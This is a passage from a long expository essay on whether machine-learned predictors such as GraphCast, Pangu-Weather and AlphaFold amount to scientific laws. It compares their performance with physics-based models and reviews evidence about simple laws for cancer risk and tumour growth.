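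Once trained, such a network takes very little computation to run. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) used 16 processor-core hours for each experiment with Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei. Similar experiments with ICON, the German weather service's physics-based model, took 2,900 core hours on a 20 km grid and 1.3 million on a 2.5 km grid, even though the latter covered far fewer forecasts.

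### Learned forecasts in daily use

Forecasting centres now run learned models alongside their physics-based ones. ECMWF put AIFS-ENS into service in July 2025. It produces an ensemble, which is a set of slightly different forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. ECMWF reported that AIFS-ENS beat the physics-based ensemble on many measures, by up to 20%. But its grid was coarser, 31 km against 9 km, and it still takes its starting state from the physics-based system. In December 2025 the US weather agency NOAA introduced AIGFS, a version of GraphCast that it had trained further on its own data. NOAA said that AIGFS used 0.3% of the computing power of its conventional model for a 16-day forecast, and that it predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better at longer range but their strength worse. *AICON* (2026) describes the German weather service's own learned model.

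Results for rare and extreme weather are mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three learned ensemble models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational ones beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and by a larger margin near the cyclones than globally. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall but did badly on rare sharp turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that ECMWF's physics-based model was also better at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The learned models they tested underestimated these records, and the error grew with the margin over the previous record.

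### Do tiny disturbances grow fast enough?

Lorenz's limit exists because tiny errors grow much faster than large ones. Selz and Craig tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces this faster growth. They started it and ICON from the weather of 26 June 2021, a day with many thunderstorms over North America, and added small disturbances to make an ensemble. They measured how far the winds in the ensemble spread apart over three days.

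With disturbances as large as today's measurement errors, the two models behaved much alike after the first day. Selz and Craig then made the disturbances 1,000 times smaller, so the initial spread, which is a squared quantity, was a million times smaller. In ICON on the 2.5 km grid, the spread grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours. In Pangu-Weather, it only tripled in three days and ended about 100,000 times smaller than ICON's. If the real atmosphere behaved like Pangu-Weather, ever better measurements would extend the forecast without limit.

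Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, repeated the test with six learned models of different designs. Some showed no fast growth, and in the others it came from numerical noise. In two of them, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth disappeared when the same model ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. In ICON, by contrast, the early growth occurred where it was raining, as theory predicts. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four newer learned ensemble models, which add randomness of their own, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The learned models still had difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth at small scales, though this study also used only the June 2021 start date.

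Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing growth to the training data. ERA5 leaves out small, fast motions such as individual thunderclouds, so a network trained on it learns a smoother atmosphere. They tested this on a toy system, also devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no explosive growth of tiny errors. When they trained a network of the same design on all the variables at short intervals, tiny errors did grow explosively, and its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

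This is a useful form of coarse-graining because the network learns the average effect of small eddies on large ones, as a turbulence closure is meant to, without tracking the small eddies and their errors. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. Its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with 1-hour steps. Part of that drop probably comes simply from error accumulating, since each step adds some error and the 1-hour model needs 24 times as many steps to cover the same period.

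### A month of skill in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked how far ahead a learned model could follow the real weather if it started from the best possible state. They ran a version of GraphCast with a coarse, one-degree grid from ERA5 data at 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, and compared each forecast with the actual weather. Because every step of a neural network has a derivative, they could calculate how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjust those numbers slightly to reduce it, and run the forecast again. They repeated this hundreds of times for each date.

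The adjusted starting states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim extended the adjustment to 32 days. The forecast pressure patterns stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and significantly better than chance for 33. The changes to the starting states were no larger than typical errors in estimates of the current weather.

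These runs were not forecasts in the ordinary sense, because the method needs data on the weather of the following weeks to find its starting state. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that such states exist, not as a way to find them in time to make a forecast.

They read the result as evidence against a two-week limit. If errors from small eddies spoiled the large patterns within two weeks, they argue, no choice of starting state should let a model without those eddies follow the real atmosphere for a month. Perhaps small errors affect large scales only weakly, in which case the slow error growth in learned models is correct. Several checks support this reading. The adjusted forecasts were not simply blurred, which could have lowered their error scores artificially. In a trial of twelve cases, the method worked equally well on a second reanalysis. The average adjustment also strengthened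 the tropical circulation, which balloon measurements suggest is too weak in ERA5.

Alternatively, the month of skill may reflect GraphCast's smoothness. The adjustment could change about 10.8 million numbers, and those changes could cancel GraphCast's mistakes as well as errors in the starting weather. When Vonich and Hakim started Pangu-Weather from the adjusted states, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the difference may be because Pangu-Weather has a finer grid and could use only part of the adjusted data.

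Their own later experiment strengthens this second reading. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted a small part of GraphCast's weights instead of the starting state, separately for each of 36 dates. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. So a large gain doesn't show that the starting state caused the error. In another trial, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gain in GraphCast from the starting state alone then fell from 79% to 31%, while the gain in Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. They now say that possible overfitting makes them less certain of their 30-day interpretation.

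Hindsight is also powerful in any chaotic system. Anyone who has seen 40 colours go by in Wolfram's row of cells can write down the starting row that produces them, but this doesn't help to predict the forty-first. In GraphCast, small errors double about once a day after an initial dip, so they grow roughly a billionfold over 30 days. A change of about a billionth of a degree at the start could then shift a temperature by a degree at the end, and no instrument measures the atmosphere that finely. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a learned model to make small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and produced a storm that followed a track like Hurricane Sandy's. Matching a month of global weather is much harder than redirecting one storm, but both experiments depend on knowing the desired outcome.

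The second reading therefore has better support, and the result does not change Lorenz's limit. It doesn't confirm the limit either, because the fast error growth that implies the limit comes from physics-based simulations, which could have errors of their own. Running a model like ICON on its 2.5 km grid from the adjusted starting states would be a more direct test. The question is not yet urgent for daily forecasting. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that small-scale errors will dominate only once errors in the starting state fall to about a tenth of their present size.

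### Forecasting storms stronger than any in training

Forecasters also need warning of storms unlike those on record. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained copies of FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One copy received all the data, and another received the data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, which have sustained winds of at least 178 km/h. They tested the copies on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose winds exceeded 250 km/h.

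Both copies of the model forecast ordinary global weather equally well, so a routine score would not have revealed a problem. But the copy trained without strong cyclones consistently forecast the Category 5 storms as too weak, because it had not learned from weaker storms how stronger ones develop.

Other copies were trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin, so the network could apply what it had learned from strong storms in other basins. Having strong storms in the training data mattered more than where they occurred. The experiment used one fairly early model. The good cyclone results from 2026 don't contradict its findings, because those models had strong storms in their training data.

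### Forecasting skill without a new law

Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into three groups: new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks. They place learned weather prediction in the first group. They also observe that a theory's failure can show which of its assumptions is wrong, whereas a failed predictor can only be retrained.

Sun and colleagues' experiment shows a practical difference between learned and physics-based models. A physics-based model computes the weather from the equations of fluid motion, so it can produce a Category 5 cyclone without having been given an example. Researchers use the same equations, with different constants, for the atmosphere of Mars, where a network trained on ERA5 would be useless. But physics-based models also rely on approximate formulas for clouds and other processes too small for their grids,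 and part of the learned models' advantage probably comes from handling these processes better. Whatever GraphCast has learned about them is spread across some 37 million weights and mixed with everything else it has learned about the weather.

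## Protein structure: accurate prediction without a short law

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds, and its function in the body depends on the shape it folds into. Physicists know the forces between its atoms, just as they know the equations of the atmosphere. Forecasters used those equations to make useful weather forecasts long before they had neural networks, but for fifty years nobody could reliably calculate a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids.

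### Anfinsen's experiment and Levinthal's calculation

Around 1960 the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen used chemicals to unfold the enzyme ribonuclease and then removed them. The chain folded up again and the enzyme worked as before. Nothing else from the cell was in the test tube, so the sequence of amino acids must have been enough to fix the shape. Anfinsen concluded that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, a quantity that combines the forces between atoms with the effect of random thermal motion. Some proteins are exceptions and switch between two shapes, and many have long stretches that never settle into one.

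In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain could not find this shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁷ years, yet real proteins often fold in milliseconds. Hassabis and Manyika put the number of possible shapes for an average protein at roughly 10³⁰⁰.

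But a chain does not have to try whole shapes. If each of the 100 amino acids could find its position independently, 300 trials would be enough. Real amino acids affect one another, but in 1992 Robert Zwanzig and colleagues showed with a simple model that a small energy penalty for locally wrong positions reduces the folding time to a realistic length.

This explains how proteins can fold, but it does not predict the shape of a particular protein. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) write in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* that an energy function that is both accurate and quick to evaluate is hard to construct, and that even a perfect one would require an enormous search for its lowest point. Simulation avoids this search by following the atoms as they move, but at two femtoseconds a step, one millisecond of folding takes 500 billion steps. In 2011, D. E.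 Shaw Research simulated the folding of 12 small proteins this way on a supercomputer built for the purpose.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, gets much of its information from evolution. Given a sequence, the program searches databases for related proteins, often the same protein in other species, and lines them up in a table with one row per protein. Suppose position 20 has a positive charge and position 85 a negative one, and in relatives where position 20 is negative, position 85 is positive. Although they are 65 places apart in the chain, the two positions are probably in contact, because a change in one would have damaged the protein without a matching change in the other.

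The network passes this table through 48 layers, together with a second table that has an entry for every pair of positions. Distances in a real object have to be consistent, so if A is 5 angstroms from B and B is 6 from C, A and C can be at most 11 apart (an angstrom is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The designers therefore made each layer update a pair's entry by combining it with the entries that link the two positions to each of the others. The last part of the network converts the result into coordinates and gives each amino acid a confidence score.

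In *Match and Correct*, Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) trained simple regression models to predict the distances in the final structure from the pair table at each layer of OpenFold, an open-source copy of AlphaFold 2. For 552 proteins, the simplest model's R² rose from 0.50 at the start to 0.83 by layer 18, hardly changed until layer 33, and then rose to 0.93. The distances predicted from layer 9 were already accurate enough to reconstruct the right overall fold. Across the layers, the predicted distances twice became less consistent with one another and then more consistent. Khire and colleagues suggest that the network repeatedly takes in evolutionary evidence and then corrects the geometry, but randomly rearranged errors produced a similar pattern, so the data do not establish that the network has a specific correction step.

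AlphaFold 2 became famous for its results at CASP, a competition held every two years in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not published, or are about to determine. *How is AI impacting science?* (Nielsen, 2023) describes the score as very roughly the percentage of amino acids in the right place. In the hardest category, for proteins with few known relatives whose structure is known, winners in the 2010s usually scored between 30 and 50. AlphaFold 2 scored 87 at CASP14 in 2020. Across all categories, its typical backbone error was 0.96 angstroms, which is less than the length of a carbon-carbon bond. The next-best entrant's was 2.8 angstroms.

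AlphaFold depended on a great deal of earlier work. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, held about 170,000 entries when DeepMind trained the network. In Dwarkesh's *Michael Nielsen*, Nielsen estimates that obtaining such structures cost several billion dollars and calls AlphaFold mainly a story of data acquisition. The designers also built in knowledge of chemistry, such as the fixed geometry of each amino acid and penalties for impossible bonds.

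Even so, the network could have learned from less data. OpenFold still matched the first (2018) version of AlphaFold when trained without 95% of the known broad classes of fold. It did slightly better than that version when trained on a random sample of 1,000 structures, and with 10,000 it was almost as accurate as with the full set. A program that only stored known structures could not have done this.

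DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. The European Bioinformatics Institute rated 35% of them very accurate and another 45% good enough for some purposes, according to *Using AlphaFold Predictions in Viral Research*.

### A short cut that is not short

Whether AlphaFold 2 found a law depends partly on the network's length. Its 93 million parameters take about 1.5 billion bits at 16 bits each. Suppose a protein has roughly 300 amino acids and each takes about 10 bits to place. The 170,000 measured structures then take about 500 million bits, a third of the network's length. The 200 million predicted structures would take 600 billion bits, or 400 times the network's length, but this comparison overstates how much the network compresses the data. Many of those proteins are near-copies of one another, some of the predictions are wrong, and each prediction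 needs its own table of related sequences.

AlphaFold 2 works for new proteins, as a simple law must, but it is not clearly much shorter than the observations it explains. It predicts structures quickly, without the billions of steps of a simulation, but nobody can write its method down briefly. Rule 30 is the opposite case, because its rule fits in eight bits but there is no known fast way to compute its results.

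Short rules cover parts of the problem. In 1951 Linus Pauling and colleagues used the lengths and angles of chemical bonds to work out that a protein chain can coil into a helix with 3.6 amino acids per turn, each bonded to the one four places further on. This alpha helix occurs in most proteins. The rule gives the precise shape of a helix, but not where in a sequence one will start or how several helices pack together.

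### Evidence for a learned energy function

AlphaFold 2 may still have learned something closer to physics than its size suggests. Roney and Ovchinnikov proposed that it contains an approximate energy function and uses related sequences only to get near that function's lowest point. Their "energy" is a score that is best near the protein's true shape, not a measured free energy.

They tested this by withholding the related sequences. For each of 133 proteins, they had thousands of decoys, which are candidate shapes of varying quality. They gave AlphaFold the protein's sequence and one decoy at a time. They first removed most of the atoms in the decoy's side chains (the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another) so that the decoy would not reveal its sequence. They then multiplied AlphaFold's confidence scores by a measure of how closely its output matched the decoy. If AlphaFold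 had an energy function, this product should rank the decoys correctly.

| Method | Average rank correlation with true quality | Average quality of the top-ranked decoy (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, no related sequences | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, a network trained for this task | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta, an energy function designed by hand | 0.760 | 0.901 |

Without decoys or related sequences, AlphaFold's predictions for these proteins scored only 0.408 on average, and a score below 0.5 usually means the wrong fold. AlphaFold could therefore identify good shapes that it could not generate. It also beat every ranking method entered at CASP14, where the proteins were new. Roney and Ovchinnikov then used one copy of AlphaFold to propose shapes and a second to score them, which clearly improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins.

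But good ranking does not prove that a network has learned physics. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that at the later CASP16, some methods that did not use AlphaFold's confidence scores also picked out good models, including one based on dividing space into cells. Khire and colleagues mention a rival account, in which AlphaFold recognises a known type of fold from evolutionary data and then makes small geometric adjustments, though they point out that the two accounts could both be true. The decoys were also all candidate shapes for natural proteins, so they did not test whether the network works equally well on deliberately damaged proteins, as an energy function should.

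### Altered binding sites

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) ran that kind of test in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*. Co-folding models predict the shape of a protein together with another molecule attached to it, such as a drug. AlphaFold 3, one such model, placed the small molecule within 2 angstroms of its measured position in about 80% of cases on a standard benchmark. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* notes persistent concerns that such benchmarks overlap with the training data.

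Masters and colleagues began with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced all eleven amino acids that touch the ATP, first with glycine, which has almost no side chain, then with bulky phenylalanine, which should fill the binding pocket, and finally with amino acids of opposite size and polarity. In other tests, they altered the small molecule. They ran four co-folding models on every case and used physics-based simulations to estimate how often the small molecule would stay bound.

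| Case | Bound in simulation | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2 with ATP, unaltered | 61% | All four put ATP in the pocket |
| Side chains removed | 42% | All four left it there |
| Pocket filled | 0% | RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it inside; AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 shifted it partly |
| Properties reversed | 0% | All four left it in the pocket |
| ATP's negative groups replaced by three positive ones | 0% | AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 shifted it partly; the others hardly moved it |
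| Glucose in another enzyme, one methyl group added | 81% | Chai-1 moved it out; the others hardly moved it |
| The same, fully methylated | 0% | Boltz-1 left it close to its original place; the others moved it out |

Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. CDK2 was in the training data, but three of the four models also kept an inhibitor in place in MEK1, an enzyme whose structure none of them had trained on. On a set of 285 complexes, AlphaFold 3 kept the molecule in its original position in more than half of the cases it had predicted correctly before the change. Its confidence scores were of little use in identifying these errors. Among the confident predictions, 78% had the right position before the change, and 42% to 52% still had that position afterwards.

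The evidence is weaker for some alterations than for others. With the side chains removed, ATP still stayed bound 42% of the time in simulation, because it could bind to the protein's backbone, so predicting it in the pocket was not absurd. Masters and colleagues praise Chai-1 for moving glucose out after a single methyl group was added, but in their own simulation it stayed bound 81% of the time. Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, and a protein with eleven such replacements might not fold at all. The models also had to put the molecule somewhere, and they were trained on measured complexes, in which the molecule always binds. Even with these caveats, leaving ATP inside a pocket full of phenylalanine was an error.

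Masters and colleagues offer an explanation that partly reconciles their result with Roney and Ovchinnikov's. Changing eleven amino acids in a long chain hardly affects the search for related sequences, so the models probably receive the same evolutionary evidence as before, which points to an intact pocket. Roney and Ovchinnikov had withheld this evidence. Even if a network contained a fair energy function, the evolutionary evidence could still override it. The high confidence scores count against this reading, since a good energy function should have detected the overlapping atoms.

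Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, examined the whole range of shapes that a newer model, Boltz-2, can produce. At a fixed temperature, the higher a shape's free energy, the less often real molecules take it up, so the negative logarithm of a shape's probability gives its free energy in thermal units. The same formula converts a model's output frequencies into an energy landscape. Seeing a one-in-a-million shape would take about a million runs, so Hasyim altered the random numbers behind each prediction step by step to steer the results towards rare shapes, then corrected for the steering. Boltz-2 produced physically reasonable changes of shape, but it produced shapes like the crystal structures in its training data too often. Hasyim concludes that the model has both learned physics and memorised examples.

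*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) stresses that predicting a protein's fold is a different task from predicting how a particular mutation changes its shape. A simple law would handle both, because the same forces act before and after the mutation.

### Hassabis's conjecture

Hassabis draws a much broader conjecture from AlphaFold, that classical computers can efficiently learn any pattern found in nature. He argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a protein has far too many possible shapes to try, yet folds in milliseconds, so something must make the problem easier than it looks. He attributes this to selection by natural processes that remove less stable alternatives, a principle he calls "survival of the stablest". In his account, these processes include evolution for living things, weathering for mountains, and billions of years of gravity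 and collisions for planetary orbits and the shapes of asteroids.

Hassabis argues that what survives is therefore not random, and that a neural network can learn its regularities and use them to guide a search. He makes an exception for problems such as factoring large numbers, which may have no pattern to learn and may require a quantum computer. He also accepts that chaotic systems could be difficult.

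In his conversation with Manyika, he adds that training takes an enormous amount of computing but happens only once, and each answer afterwards takes little. He links this to the P versus NP problem, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. He suspects that it cannot, but thinks that training in advance gives good approximate answers to many hard natural problems. AlphaFold is not evidence about P versus NP itself, which concerns exact answers in the worst case.

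In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in a simplified model that places the chain on a cubic grid, so probably no fast method works for every sequence. But organisms use only some sequences, and evolution has favoured those that fold easily, because a chain that got stuck halfway would usually be useless or harmful. Unlike mountains and planets, proteins also have an evolutionary record of related sequences, and AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when it finds fewer than about 30 of them.

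His other examples are less convincing. Kepler's laws hold just as well for a comet that passes the Sun once as for a planet that has survived for 4.5 billion years, so their simplicity comes from gravity, not selection. Survival doesn't make an orbit predictable either. Jacques Laskar calculated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to 150 metres after 10 million years, but to 150 million kilometres after 100 million.

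Asteroids show what survival can do. Many are loose piles of rubble, which fly apart if they spin so fast that gravity can no longer hold material at the equator. For a sphere of density ρ, the shortest safe rotation period P satisfies

P² = 3π/(Gρ)

The radius cancels out. At 2.2 times the density of water, P is 2.2 hours, and very few asteroids wider than about 200 metres spin faster than that. Selection produced this simple law, which limits how fast such asteroids spin but does not determine the shape of any individual one.

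A model can also learn to predict things that selection did not shape. GraphCast forecasts storms, which don't last long enough to be selected. Kolmogorov's spectrum likewise describes turbulent eddies that vanish in seconds. Selection can even favour disorder, as in moths that fly erratically when they hear a bat.

Where nothing has selected for structure, results vary. Networks learned to predict rule 15, for example, but could not predict rule 30 many steps ahead. Molten glass, which has no evolutionary history, usually gets stuck as it cools and never reaches its lowest-energy arrangement, so nature does not always solve the hard problem of finding it. More generally, cryptography implies that if one-way functions exist, some short, fast programs have outputs that no efficient learner can predict from examples. A process that runs quickly in nature could in principle be just as hard to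 predict.

Hassabis could reply that such programs are man-made, like factoring problems. That would defend the conjecture only if he could define "natural" as something other than "learnable". He told Fridman that he and some colleagues were working on a formal class of problems that neural networks can solve in this way. Until they define it, AlphaFold is good evidence about proteins but much weaker evidence about nature in general.

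### Prediction without explanation

The philosopher Eric Winsberg, in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, thinks that science need not end in short theories. Newton could derive orbits and tides from four equations because fine details do not matter at those scales, but in a protein many atomic forces matter at once. Winsberg argues that simple theories may suit some parts of reality, but that nobody has reason to insist on them everywhere. Drug research gives his view some practical support. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports that searches for new drug-like molecules did about as well starting from AlphaFold 2's structures as from measured ones.

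In *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI*, Coveney and Highfield (2026) consider theory indispensable. They point to the unphysical output of co-folding models and to the network that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law, and compare machine learning to a "glorified 'look up' table". OpenFold's results with most types of fold removed from its training data show that this comparison goes too far for proteins. Coveney and Highfield's advice to combine learned models with physical constraints fits Masters and colleagues' findings better.

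Nielsen sees three ways to regard a model like AlphaFold. A traditionalist would say it is useful but has too many free parameters to be an explanation. Alternatively, it might contain many small explanations that researchers can extract. Nielsen is most interested in a third possibility, that it is a new type of object that people could merge, distil or simplify, as they now use computers to manipulate hundred-page equations.

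Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum trained a much smaller network to add whole numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113) and worked out how it did so. The network first memorised its examples and later began to answer new ones correctly. After weeks of work, they found that it converted the numbers into waves and added their phases. Nobody has extracted a comparable method from AlphaFold. Khire and colleagues' measurements show when distances become readable, but not the rule that produces them.

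Patel doubts that this approach would find a new theory. He argues that if someone in 1500 had trained a network on data about the planets and examined its inner workings, they would have found a series of epicycles, the small extra circles in Ptolemy's system. Training that only reduces errors would not have led them to Copernicus's system, which was less accurate. Nielsen replies that researchers could force a complicated model into ever simpler forms, but he concedes that we do not yet know what to do with such models.

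Shalyt and colleagues liken today's predictors to ancient eclipse forecasting. They see AI as repeating the history of physics in reverse, moving from formulas to prediction. They attribute this to incentives, since prediction brings immediate benefits, rather than to any law of how AI must develop. They leave open whether protein folding has no closed-form formula or scientists have missed the underlying laws.

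Researchers have found no short formula for protein structure in fifty years, but one may still exist. AlphaFold's size does not settle the question, because its designers trained it for accuracy and did not look for the smallest network that would work. Training on 10,000 structures was nearly enough, which suggests that proteins share a limited set of regularities. Researchers could test how short a rule might be by training smaller and smaller networks until accuracy falls. Each smaller network that remained accurate would lower the known upper limit on the rule's length.

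## Cancer: partial regularities and slow experiments

Unlike AlphaFold, which had to predict only a protein's shape, cancer researchers have no single quantity to predict. Cancer is a group of more than a hundred diseases in which the body's cells multiply when they should not and invade other tissues. Even two tumours of the same organ can differ in most of their mutations. Researchers nevertheless spent much of the twentieth century looking for one cause behind all cancers.

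### The search for a single cause

In the 1920s the German biochemist Otto Warburg found that slices of tumour turn glucose into lactic acid even when they have plenty of oxygen. Healthy tissue mostly does this when oxygen runs short, because burning glucose completely yields about 15 times as much usable energy. Warburg concluded that damaged respiration causes cancer, and he still defended this view in 1956. Later researchers found that respiration works in many tumours, and that mutated growth genes often cause the change in metabolism. Hospitals still use Warburg's observation in PET scans, where the patient receives slightly radioactive glucose and many tumours show up because they absorb more of it than the surrounding tissue.

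Viruses were the next candidate. Peyton Rous had shown in 1911 that a virus causes tumours in chickens, and in 1964 the US National Cancer Institute began a programme to find viruses that cause cancer in humans. The institute spent hundreds of millions of dollars without finding a virus behind most human cancers. Infections do cause roughly one in eight cancers worldwide. In the 1980s Harald zur Hausen, working in Germany, linked human papillomavirus to cervical cancer, and a vaccine now prevents most cases of that disease. The American programme also paid for much of the early research on retroviruses, which later helped scientists identify HIV.

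Rous's virus led to the third candidate, that damage to the body's own genes might be enough to cause cancer. In 1976 Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus and colleagues showed that the virus's tumour-causing gene closely resembles one in healthy chickens. In 1982 several laboratories traced the cancer-causing power of DNA from a human bladder tumour to one changed letter in a gene called RAS. But a year later Hartmut Land and colleagues found that the altered RAS gene made normal rat cells cancerous only when combined with a second cancer gene, or oncogene.

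Chronic myeloid leukaemia comes closest to the original hope of a simple underlying cause. Two chromosomes swap pieces and create a single overactive enzyme. The drug imatinib blocks the enzyme, and 89% of the patients who started on it in the main trial were alive after five years. Most common tumours depend on several altered genes, and blocking one of them usually helps only for a limited time.

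### Risk and age

In 1954, Peter Armitage and Richard Doll looked for a regularity in death rates rather than a cause of cancer. They asked why the risk of many cancers rises so steeply with age, and supposed that a cell becomes cancerous only after k changes in a fixed order, each with a small, constant chance of happening in any year.

If u₁ is the yearly chance of the first change, a cell has undergone it by age t with a probability of about u₁t. The probability that it has undergone the first k − 1 changes in the right order is about u₁u₂…u_(k−1) t^(k−1)/(k−1)!, where dividing by the factorial excludes the wrong orders. The last change then has to happen in the current year. For a tissue of N cells, this gives a yearly risk of

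I(t) ≈ N u₁u₂…u_k t^(k−1)/(k−1)!

Everything except t is constant, so the risk is proportional to age^(k−1). With k = 6, doubling age multiplies the risk by 2⁵ = 32, so someone aged 70 would have 32 times the risk of someone aged 35. Armitage and Doll found curves of about this steepness for several cancers in England and Wales, which suggested six or seven stages.

A related formula describes smoking. In 1978 Doll and Richard Peto found that the lung cancer risk of regular smokers was roughly proportional to

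(cigarettes per day + 6)² × (age − 22.5)^4.5

Going from 20 to 40 cigarettes a day triples the result. Going from age 42.5 to 62.5 while smoking the same number a day multiplies it by 23, so how long someone smokes matters more than how many cigarettes they smoke a day.

The multistage law fails in several cases. Some leukaemias are most common in small children, and testicular cancer is most common in young men. The rise in breast cancer slows around menopause. The incidence of many cancers levels off or falls after about 85. Under the formula, risk also rises in proportion to the number of cells, N, but a whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and does not get cancer a thousand times as often.

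The curve also does not show the number of mutations. In 1957 Armitage and Doll themselves showed that two changes could produce a similar curve if the partly altered cells multiplied in between, so different mechanisms fit the same death rates. In 2017 Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues estimated from tumour DNA that an average of about four mutations drive the disease, with large differences between organs. The formula is a simple law for many adult cancers over part of adult life, but it predicts rates in a population and is of very little use for predicting what will happen to an individual patient.

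### Stem-cell divisions and "bad luck"

In 2015 Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein compared cancer risk across tissues instead of ages. Stem cells are the long-lived cells that replace the others in a tissue, and they make a few errors in copying their DNA each time they divide. For 31 types of cancer, Tomasetti and Vogelstein estimated how many times the tissue's stem cells divide in a lifetime and compared this with the lifetime risk of that cancer. On logarithmic scales, the correlation was 0.81.

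A correlation of 0.81, or about 0.65 when squared, does not imply that two-thirds of cancers are bad luck, although newspapers reported that they are. If pollution multiplied the risk in every tissue by ten, every point would move up by the same distance on a logarithmic scale. The correlation would still be 0.81, but nine out of ten cancers would be preventable.

Song Wu and colleagues estimated in reply that outside factors account for 70 to 90% of the risk of most common cancers. Tomasetti, Vogelstein and Lu Li answered in 2017 with data from 69 countries, in which the correlation was about as strong. This time they also estimated that 66% of the mutations came from copying errors, 29% from the environment and 5% from inheritance. They pointed out that these percentages do not measure how many cases are preventable. If a tumour needs three mutations, and tobacco smoke causes one and copying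 errors cause the other two, the patient would not have developed the tumour without smoking, even though copying errors account for two-thirds of the mutations.

The correlation is loose for a law. In the 2015 data, colon stem cells divide about 4 times as many times in total as those of the small intestine, but colon cancer is about 70 times as common as cancer of the small intestine. A prediction of the risk in a new tissue based on the number of divisions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

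### A scaling law for tumour growth

Víctor Pérez-García and colleagues proposed a law for individual tumours in 2020. In PET scans of several types of cancer, they found that a tumour's total glucose uptake grows roughly as its volume V to the power 5/4, so a tumour 16 times as large takes up 32 times as much. If growth follows uptake, then

dV/dt = αV^(5/4)

where α is a constant. The solution is

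V(t) = V₀/(1 − t/t*)⁴, with t* = 4/(αV₀^(1/4))

where V₀ is the starting volume. The volume becomes infinite at time t*, as the speed does in the blow-ups of fluid dynamics. Each doubling takes 84% as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 days, the next takes 84 and the one after that 71, and all further doublings together would be over within 629 days of the start. In reality the tumour runs out of space or blood, or the patient dies, long before then.

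Pérez-García and colleagues attributed the acceleration to evolution, in which faster-growing cells gradually take over the tumour. Older growth laws predict instead that growth slows as the tumour gets larger. One of them, the Gompertz curve, fits many tumours in laboratory animals.

Much of the evidence for the exponent comes from comparing different patients at one moment rather than following individual tumours as they grow. PET scanners also blur small objects and so underestimate their uptake, which could by itself raise the measured exponent. Pérez-García and colleagues compared their equation with repeated scans of some patients, but doctors rarely leave a human tumour untreated long enough for a good test.

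### Hallmarks, mutations and tissues

Most cancer biologists organise their field with a list, not an equation. In 2000 Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg named six "hallmarks" that most cancers acquire: their cells supply their own growth signals, ignore signals to stop, resist cell death, divide without limit, attract blood vessels and invade other tissues. In 2011 they added altered metabolism and escape from the immune system, along with two conditions that help cells acquire these traits. Hanahan proposed four more additions in 2022.

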